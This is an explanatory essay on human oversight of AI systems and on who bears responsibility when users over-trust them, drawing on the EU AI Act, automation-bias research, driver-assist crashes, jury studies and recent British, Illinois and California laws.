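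### Why most cars and chatbots fall outside

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, ties the 2028 date to section A of Annex I. Vehicles come under section B because the EU already regulates them through type-approval, in which an authority must approve a model before it can be sold. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for section B products to existing laws. Article 14 therefore does not bind carmakers directly, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components.

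Private drivers would fall outside Article 26 in any case, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A company running test cars with paid safety operators could be a deployer, but no organisation has to check that someone driving home from work is competent to supervise their car. The same exclusion applies to people who use a chatbot for personal reasons.

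Annex III does not list emotional support as a high-risk use, though it does list software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. IAPP explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, function, context and actual use, so calling a system a chatbot does not settle the question. A general assistant that people use for comfort is probably not high-risk. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could be, if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A company can therefore have fewer oversight duties because it makes no medical claims, even if its users are just as distressed.

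Some systems with a listed use can also be exempt from Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, which providers assess for themselves. One ground for the exception is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But they point out that people can rely too much on a system that is meant only to support them. The exception assumes that people will exercise the independent judgement that Article 14 is supposed to protect.

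### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers debating autonomous weapons had already asked what makes human control more than a formality. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control anything.

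They set out two necessary conditions. *Tracking* means that the whole system, including its operators, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts behind them. If those reasons or facts were different, the system would behave differently. One failure they describe is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Ford's camera had a similar weakness, since it could register a look at a phone held above the wheel as a look at the road.

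*Tracing* means that every outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. When many people are involved, someone other than the person at the controls may be responsible. A pilot should check before a flight that the cockpit will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If they failed to do their part, they may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must enable operators to carry out such checks.

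The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system could be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Their account is therefore more useful for identifying when nobody is in control than for judging whether a company's control is good for its users.

### The four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look more closely at the overseer. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

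| Condition | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | The stop button does not work |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | She has a few seconds to understand a warning |
| Self-control | She can choose an action, carry it out and stay attentive | The job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
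| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests | She must make hiring fair but also recruit only the top-scoring candidates |

Sterz and colleagues hold that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what she oversees. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. So an employer who deprives an overseer of time or information also weakens the case for blaming her. This argument would help Rafaela Vasquez less, because she had chosen to stream a television show.

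All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a more recent framework, adds that oversight depends on whether errors can be detected. Even an ideal overseer will miss an error that leaves no visible sign. Under this framework, oversight works if it makes harm less likely and less severe, counting any harm the overseer causes by intervening.

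### A reviewer with 12 seconds for each reply

Suppose a company holds every chatbot reply until a reviewer clears it. She must review 300 replies an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Her screen shows the user's latest message and the proposed reply, which she can send or hold. If she holds it, she must write down why, and the whole process takes two minutes. The figures are invented.

She formally has complete causal power, because nothing reaches a user without her approval. But holding one reply takes as long as clearing ten. If she holds *h* replies in an hour, she has (3,600 − 120*h*) ÷ (300 − *h*) seconds for each of the others.

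| Replies held per hour | Seconds left for each other reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 10.9 |
| 15 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 0 |

The worse the chatbot performs, the less time she has to check it. She could keep up only by letting doubtful replies through. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may do this when they must file a report to override a system and are not sure they can justify the override.

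*Epistemic access.* She clearly fails this condition. At 240 words a minute, she can read 48 words in 12 seconds. A 100-word reply would take 25 seconds, not counting the user's message. She also cannot see the rest of the conversation, so advice to take a break from friends may look harmless to her even if the user has been withdrawing from them for weeks. Showing her the full conversation would help only if she also had time to read it.

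*Self-control.* She sees 2,400 replies in an eight-hour shift, and nearly all of them are fine. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, she has to act every 12 seconds on average, which may keep her awake. But clicking can become as automatic as nudging a Tesla's steering wheel. Regular breaks would help her concentrate, but they would not give her more time to read each reply.

*Fitting intentions.* She may care a great deal about the users, but her employer measures her speed. EDPS describes the effect of similar targets in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and sent debt notices to welfare recipients whose records did not match their tax data. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded the number issued, so many employees processed them without a proper review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests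 that good intentions are more likely when work is motivating and satisfying, which would be hard to achieve at 300 replies an hour.

The arrangement also does badly on tracking. In 12 seconds the reviewer can catch an alarming word, but probably not bad advice in calm prose, so her decisions depend more on the wording than on what the user needs. A harmful reply she misses traces back mainly to whoever set the target. She might have had some duty to warn her employer that nobody could do the job properly, but she still would not have set the target.

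If the system counted as high-risk, the software's provider could still comply with much of Article 14 by supplying a thorough manual, a notice about automation bias, a clear screen and a working hold button. The deployer sets the target, and the only words in Article 26 that obviously bear on it are "necessary support". A court could reasonably read them to include enough time, since competence and training are of little use without it, but this is not explicit in the text.

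Giving each reply a minute would take five times as many reviewers. It would be cheaper for software to clear the 240 replies that look safest and send her the other 60. Suppose the software wrongly clears 10% of the harmful replies, and she catches 80% of the harmful ones she sees when she has a minute for each. Together they would catch 72% (0.9 × 0.8). If she would catch only 40% by skimming all 300, filtering with software works much better, even though no human reads most of the replies. But if the software wrongly clears more than half of the harmful replies, skimming works better. The company would have to measure these rates to know which option is safer.

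### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policy documents from around the world and argues that people mostly cannot do what such rules expect. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is little evidence that combining people and algorithms reliably leads to better decisions than either would make alone. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, and training and confidence scores do not consistently help. Critics also object that having a human nominally in charge can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green wants evidence that people can oversee these systems before anyone relies on them to do so.

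Some of the evidence in the EDPS's paper supports him. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending made decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

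EDPS also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is harder to interpret, because if VioGén were right 95% of the time, ideal officers would agree with it exactly that often. To judge their oversight, we would need to know whether the officers disagreed in the right cases, which we can't tell from the rate of agreement.

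Sterz and colleagues reply that people do sometimes catch a system's errors, and that better design can make more use of them. In one method, the software produces a set of possible answers that has a known probability of containing the correct one. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks this has made joint decisions more accurate, because people focus on the cases where the software is unsure. However, the method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it does not suit a chatbot that can write anything.

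The EDPS accepts much of the criticism. It says oversight cannot make up for a defective system, and that systems which violate fundamental rights should be banned. But it still regards oversight as a useful safeguard alongside others, if overseers have enough time, are trained with examples of the system failing, and can override it without fear of the consequences.

The EDPS also recommends having a second person check critical decisions. If two reviewers each miss 40% of harmful replies and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But two reviewers who each have only 12 seconds and lack the same context will tend to miss the same replies. Hiding each reviewer's decision from the other, as the EDPS suggests for some settings, prevents copying but does not remove these shared causes of error.

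Green and EDPS are closer than they first appear, since EDPS wants evidence to guide the design of oversight. They differ mainly on what should happen when there is no evidence. Green's position is safer for a chatbot aimed at people in crisis, because an overseer may fail before anyone has measured her performance.

### Awareness of bias and the overseer's workload

Laux and Ruschemeier focus on the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It does not name others, such as *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Overseers who try too hard to avoid automation bias could reject good recommendations.

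Their main objection is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Article 14 places it on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But overreliance also depends on workload, fatigue, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. A provider may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. In Kupfer's hiring experiment, a warning about errors led people to check more thoroughly, so a notice may be worth having, but it would not give the reviewer more time.

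Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act can be read more strictly. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so in their view a provider must do more than issue a warning that changes nothing. They also read Article 26 together with Article 14 as requiring deployers to address the causes of bias that they control. This reading is sensible, but courts cannot apply it to high-risk systems until the postponed rules take effect.

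Enforcement would be difficult even then. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and sometimes people disagree about whether the decision was bad. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which an AI system picks three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. The employer might still consider the result fair, since the difference is one person, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. Unless someone can establish that the output was unfair, it is hard to prove that the overseer accepted it because of automation bias.

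They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at the time stamps on an overseer's decisions. In the reviewer's case, an average of 12 seconds per decision would be good evidence of inadequate oversight, however much she knew about automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also want harmonised standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. Companies can follow these technical documents to show compliance, but European standards bodies were still drafting them in 2025. In September of that year, the EDPS called for standard ways to measure how well oversight performs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* still listed open problems for the field in May 2026.

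Security screening already has one way to measure missed threats. EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them. A chatbot company could similarly insert harmful replies into a reviewer's queue without ever sending them to users. If the reviewer cleared 20 out of 50, her miss rate would be 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The company could then repeat the test at 60 replies an hour.

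Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and they cover only failures that testers have thought of. But if a company saw a result like that and kept the target at 300, it could hardly call its reviewer a safeguard.

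## Who should answer when a user over-trusts a system

Article 14 sets out what an overseer needs, but not who should answer for the harm if she over-trusts the system anyway. Answering for harm can mean paying for it, being punished or deserving blame, and these can fall on different parties. The Key Largo jury held the driver 67% responsible but imposed punitive damages only on Tesla. Four arguments recur in these disputes, and each leads to a different answer.

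### The user ignored a warning

Carmakers usually argue that the driver should answer for a crash because the company told her to watch the road, she could have done so, and people who knowingly take an avoidable risk are responsible for the result.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias explains why a manual might matter morally. The manual gives the operator control by describing how the machine will behave, and she accepts responsibility by using the machine as specified. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

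On Matthias's account, a manual must give more than a general warning. Ford's manual did not mention that BlueCruise ignored some stationary vehicles at high speed, so by this standard Ford gave drivers less control than its warning implied.

The weakest premise is that the driver could have kept watching. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and telling them to stay alert does not make them able to. A company can reply that the driver made an earlier choice, such as picking up a phone. That reply works against Rafaela Vasquez, who started a television show before the trip and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but less well against a driver whose mind wanders after forty minutes of watching the road.

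Blaming users might still make them more careful. Jovchevski and colleagues describe work by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Holding them accountable for a separate tracking task did not help. In Kupfer's hiring experiment, stressing responsibility had no significant benefit, so the effect probably depends on what people think they will have to justify.

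### The maker could have prevented it

One reason to hold the maker responsible is that it can study thousands of trips or conversations, while a user sees only her own. It can also change every copy of a product at once, whereas a warning has to work on each user every time. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". If responsibility should fall on that party, it should fall on the maker.

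Suppose a carmaker spends $10 million on an update that stops a motorway driving feature from working on roads with junctions. Across two million cars, that is $5 each, plus whatever the lost convenience is worth to owners. Without the update, drivers would have to pay attention on every trip to get the same protection, and the experiments suggest that many would not manage it.

One objection is that users will take less care if the company always pays. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) suggests that people might even learn to drive in ways that shift blame to the machine, for instance by not correcting its mistakes. Comparative fault reduces this problem because a careless user still bears a share of the liability. Drivers also have their own lives to protect, but the drivers in the Ford crashes still looked away.

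The argument for holding companies responsible is stronger for chatbots used by people in distress, because the user is often the person least able to recognise bad advice. But this argument is about preventing harm, and the party that can prevent it most easily may not be the one that behaved worst. To justify punishing a company, a court needs further evidence, for example that the company knew of the danger and ignored it.

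### The nearest human takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a machine's operator can similarly absorb moral and legal blame, protecting the technology's reputation. She argues that designers, managers and regulators share control of a complex system with the operator, and that responsibility should follow control. After an accident, however, blame tends to fall on the operator, who had only partial control.

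One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But no gauge in the control room directly showed the amount of cooling water, so they wrongly inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put off repairs and told workers to test valves in ways that saved time and money. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline.

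Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

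Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only component left to blame.

Operators do not always become crumple zones. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. The technicians also could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. She expects crumple zones to form mostly right after publicised accidents.

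However, some blamed operators had considerable control. Elish wrote about the Uber crash before the NTSB's final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at the company's tablet or a show. Her concept sets no threshold for how much control justifies blame. A fairer test is whether a competent person in the same seat, with the same equipment and training, would probably have prevented the harm. Vasquez does badly on this test because the NTSB thought an attentive driver would have had time to begin responding. The Air France pilots do better because their training and the cockpit's warnings made the mistake more likely.

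### Nobody had enough control

Matthias takes the link between control and responsibility further. His argument, in outline, is this:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in every situation.
3. The operator cannot predict it either, and often cannot supervise it in real time.
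4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. In one example, a lift learns from the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker can prove that the software will reduce waiting times overall, but cannot predict what it will do on a given afternoon. The lift has to make mistakes to learn, so the maker cannot remove them all. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic.

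But the second premise does not support the conclusion, because a maker can control a risk without predicting each accident. A firm that stores fireworks beside a school does not know which one will catch fire, but it is responsible for storing them there. OpenAI cannot predict every reply ChatGPT will give, but it can measure how often replies fail and decide whether to release the model. Matthias points out that such statistics give no guarantee in the individual case, but people regularly answer for risks they knew only as rates.

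Driver assistance also fits his argument poorly because his hardest case is a machine that keeps learning while in use. Uber's engineers could explain afterwards why the software had kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions, because they had written the rule that made it do so. A language model comes closer to his case, since nobody can trace a harmful reply to a line of code. Even then, the problem may be that too many people share responsibility, from those who trained the model to those who approved its release, and each can blame another.

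A smaller gap remains when a company tests a product carefully, discloses a low error rate and responds quickly to problems, and the user behaves sensibly, because the product can still cause harm. Matthias points out that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. This compensates the victim without requiring anyone to be guilty.

### Weak and strong automation bias

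Whether a user deserves blame also depends on what she knew. Jovchevski and colleagues use *weak automation bias* for following a system without checking accessible evidence against it, and *strong automation bias* for following it despite knowing of that evidence. The San Antonio driver seems to have shown weak bias, since he kept looking at a screen while the stopped Honda was in plain view.

Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that weak bias amounts to negligence when the stakes are high. The operator meant no harm, but she should have known better because she had access to the evidence and a duty to check it. They describe strong bias as deference, because the operator gives the machine's judgement more authority than her own. They consider this a moral failure too, since she is there to exercise her own judgement. She cannot justify a life-and-death decision by saying that the machine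 is usually right if she had seen signs that it was wrong this time.

Both labels depend on what counts as accessible evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues define this as information that a person with the right expertise could recognise as contradictory "with optimal cognitive effort". They exclude evidence that is unreasonably hard to check because of workload or bad design, which excuses a reviewer who has 12 seconds to approve each chatbot reply. But "optimal" is too demanding for someone who has been monitoring a machine for an hour, so a court should ask what they could have noticed with reasonable effort.

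Their main example of strong bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own earlier assessment.

| Effect of adopting the AI's advice | Estimates | Share of all 560 |
|---|---|---|
| It improved the answer | 29 | 5.2% |
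| It replaced a correct answer with a wrong one | 38 | 6.8% |

Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 errors as strong automation bias, but the experts may have had equally good reasons when they decided the other 29 cases. If two pathologists reason in the same way and only one is wrong, the difference may be luck. The evidence for blame is stronger when someone keeps deferring after repeated errors, or knows that the system is weak on the kind of case in front of her.

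Jovchevski and colleagues consider a related objection, that it may be rational for an unsure person to defer to a good system. They answer with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy but is not confident. He knows that the AI's training data underrepresents gig workers like her, yet he accepts its high-risk rating because the AI has usually been accurate. His self-doubt does not excuse him, because he has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

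People sometimes follow an AI against their own judgment. In a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), participants decided whether to cooperate with another player. Of those who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

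The argument that an operator is negligent depends on her role and her duty to other people, so it does not apply to a lonely chatbot user. A man asking about his own friendships has no such role, and the harm falls mainly on him. He may be wrong to trust the reply, but that is a weak reason to excuse the company that supplied it.

### How people divide the blame

Juries decide many of these cases, so it matters how ordinary people assign blame. The figures here come from the preprint of a study that Awad and colleagues published in 2020. In one experiment, 779 Americans read about cars that killed a pedestrian. They rated the person in the car, and either the car or its maker, from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death. The table gives the averages for crashes in which nobody steered away.

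| Who was driving | Blame for the person | Blame for the car or maker |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Person, with the car as backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Car, with the person as backup | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Car alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Adding a human backup cut the blame for the car or its maker by 16 points and more than doubled the blame for the person, although the car had made the same mistake. When only one of the two made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, participants blamed that one about equally whether it was human or machine. So they were not generally lenient towards machines.

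The reason is unclear. Participants rated the person and the car as equally competent, so low expectations of the technology do not explain the result. The pattern disappeared in a third experiment, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five and there was no clearly correct choice.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too easy on carmakers when both driver and car fail, leaving companies with little reason to improve their designs. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when people blamed drivers for injuries that better-designed cars would have prevented. They suggest that national safety rules may be needed.

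The Key Largo verdict supports only half of this prediction. As shares of a total, the ratings for a car with a human backup are 54% for the person and 46% for the car or maker. The jury assigned the driver even more, 67%, but it also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla. Jurors hear evidence about marketing, earlier crashes and what the company knew, which a short written scenario leaves out.

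In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people excuse a driver who was less able to respond. Each of their 250 participants read one of five versions of a crash in which a car suddenly prompted its driver to take over and she failed. Depending on the version, she had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming, and the distractions were meant to be either short or long.

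Participants understood that distraction made the driver less aware and less able to avoid the crash. They still rated her responsibility 56 points higher than the manufacturer's and 65 points higher than the car's. Their view of her ability to avoid the crash had no significant effect on how much they blamed her. It also did not matter whether she had chosen the distraction or her mind had wandered.

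Beckers and colleagues think this is unfair, because people's minds wander when they supervise for long periods. Their evidence shows that people blame drivers even when they consider them less able to respond, but it does not show that the drivers were unable to avoid the crash. Participants may also have thought that a driver who agreed to supervise had a duty to stay alert. Few of them probably knew how hard that is, so expert evidence might change a juror's mind.

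### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Legislators can settle some of these questions before a crash happens. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, typically the carmaker or software developer, can become the "authorised self-driving entity" for a car that can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The company then answers to regulators for how the car drives. The safety principles used for authorisation must be designed to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

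The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, she commits no offence. She still has a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends after a transition period, and she is then legally responsible for the driving even if she has not touched the wheel.

Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it gives them false safety information or withholds information they need. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore do not have to prove a software defect to be paid. This arrangement is close to the sharing of costs that Matthias had in mind.

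The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme still depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned for pilots of driverless passenger services to start in spring 2026 and for the full scheme to be in place in the second half of 2027. Until authorisations begin, drivers cannot claim the immunity, and regulators have no authorised carmaker to penalise.

The main objection is to the handover, when a user-in-charge who may legally have stopped watching the road has to understand the traffic and take control within a limited time. International rules for automated lane-keeping systems give a driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins its own emergency stop. At 70 mph, a car covers about 313 metres in that time. If the period is too short, the user will still become Elish's crumple zone when the immunity ends, blamed for a crash they had little chance to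 prevent. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring the car to give enough time and to cope safely if nobody responds, but its success depends largely on how strictly regulators test both.

The immunity doesn't cover Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise, whose drivers are as responsible for a crash as they would be in an ordinary car. But the Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

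### Illinois's therapy law

For mental health, Illinois instead restricts what people may delegate to AI. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional.

Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they remain fully responsible for its work. Clients must consent in writing before AI helps with records of a recorded or transcribed session. Therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves the plan.

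Illinois's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The makers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, soon responded to the law by blocking users in the state and urging them to complain to their legislators. The makers argued that the law shut out products like theirs while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm.

That is the main objection to the law, and it has some merit. The act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and a company can state that its general assistant offers none. People in distress may therefore lose a product that clinicians helped design but keep one built for other purposes. The ban also seems to cover an arrangement like the Therabot trial, if a company offered it as treatment. Supporters can reply that the trial is poor evidence for letting companies sell such products widely.

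Under the rule on treatment plans, a therapist who signs a plan drafted by AI is responsible for it, even if she didn't check it closely. If her employer gave her enough time to check it and she didn't use it, that is a clear case of weak automation bias. If her employer gave her an hour to approve 40 plans, the law still holds her responsible, even though she didn't choose that workload.

### California's companion-chatbot law and other measures

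Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that run companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The companies must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

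| State law | In force since | Main rule | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, AB 406 | July 2025 | AI companies may not claim that their products provide professional mental-health care | State authorities |
| Illinois, therapy act | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | State licensing department |
| New York, companion law | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | Attorney general |
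| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Companies must tell users about the AI and have a suicide-prevention procedure | Injured users |

SB 243 is unusual in allowing injured users to sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But a company could comply by repeating the same crisis number to a user who never calls it, a problem the Raine case had already raised. Starting in July 2027, companies must send the state annual reports that include how many crisis referrals they made, but that number does not show whether anyone got help.

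In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The agency was making an inquiry and did not accuse them of breaking the law. The following month, two senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though his proposal for a national law would have exempted state rules on child safety.

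Another California law, AB 316, addresses the responsibility gap. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its product did not cause the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault, including a user who trusted the system too much.
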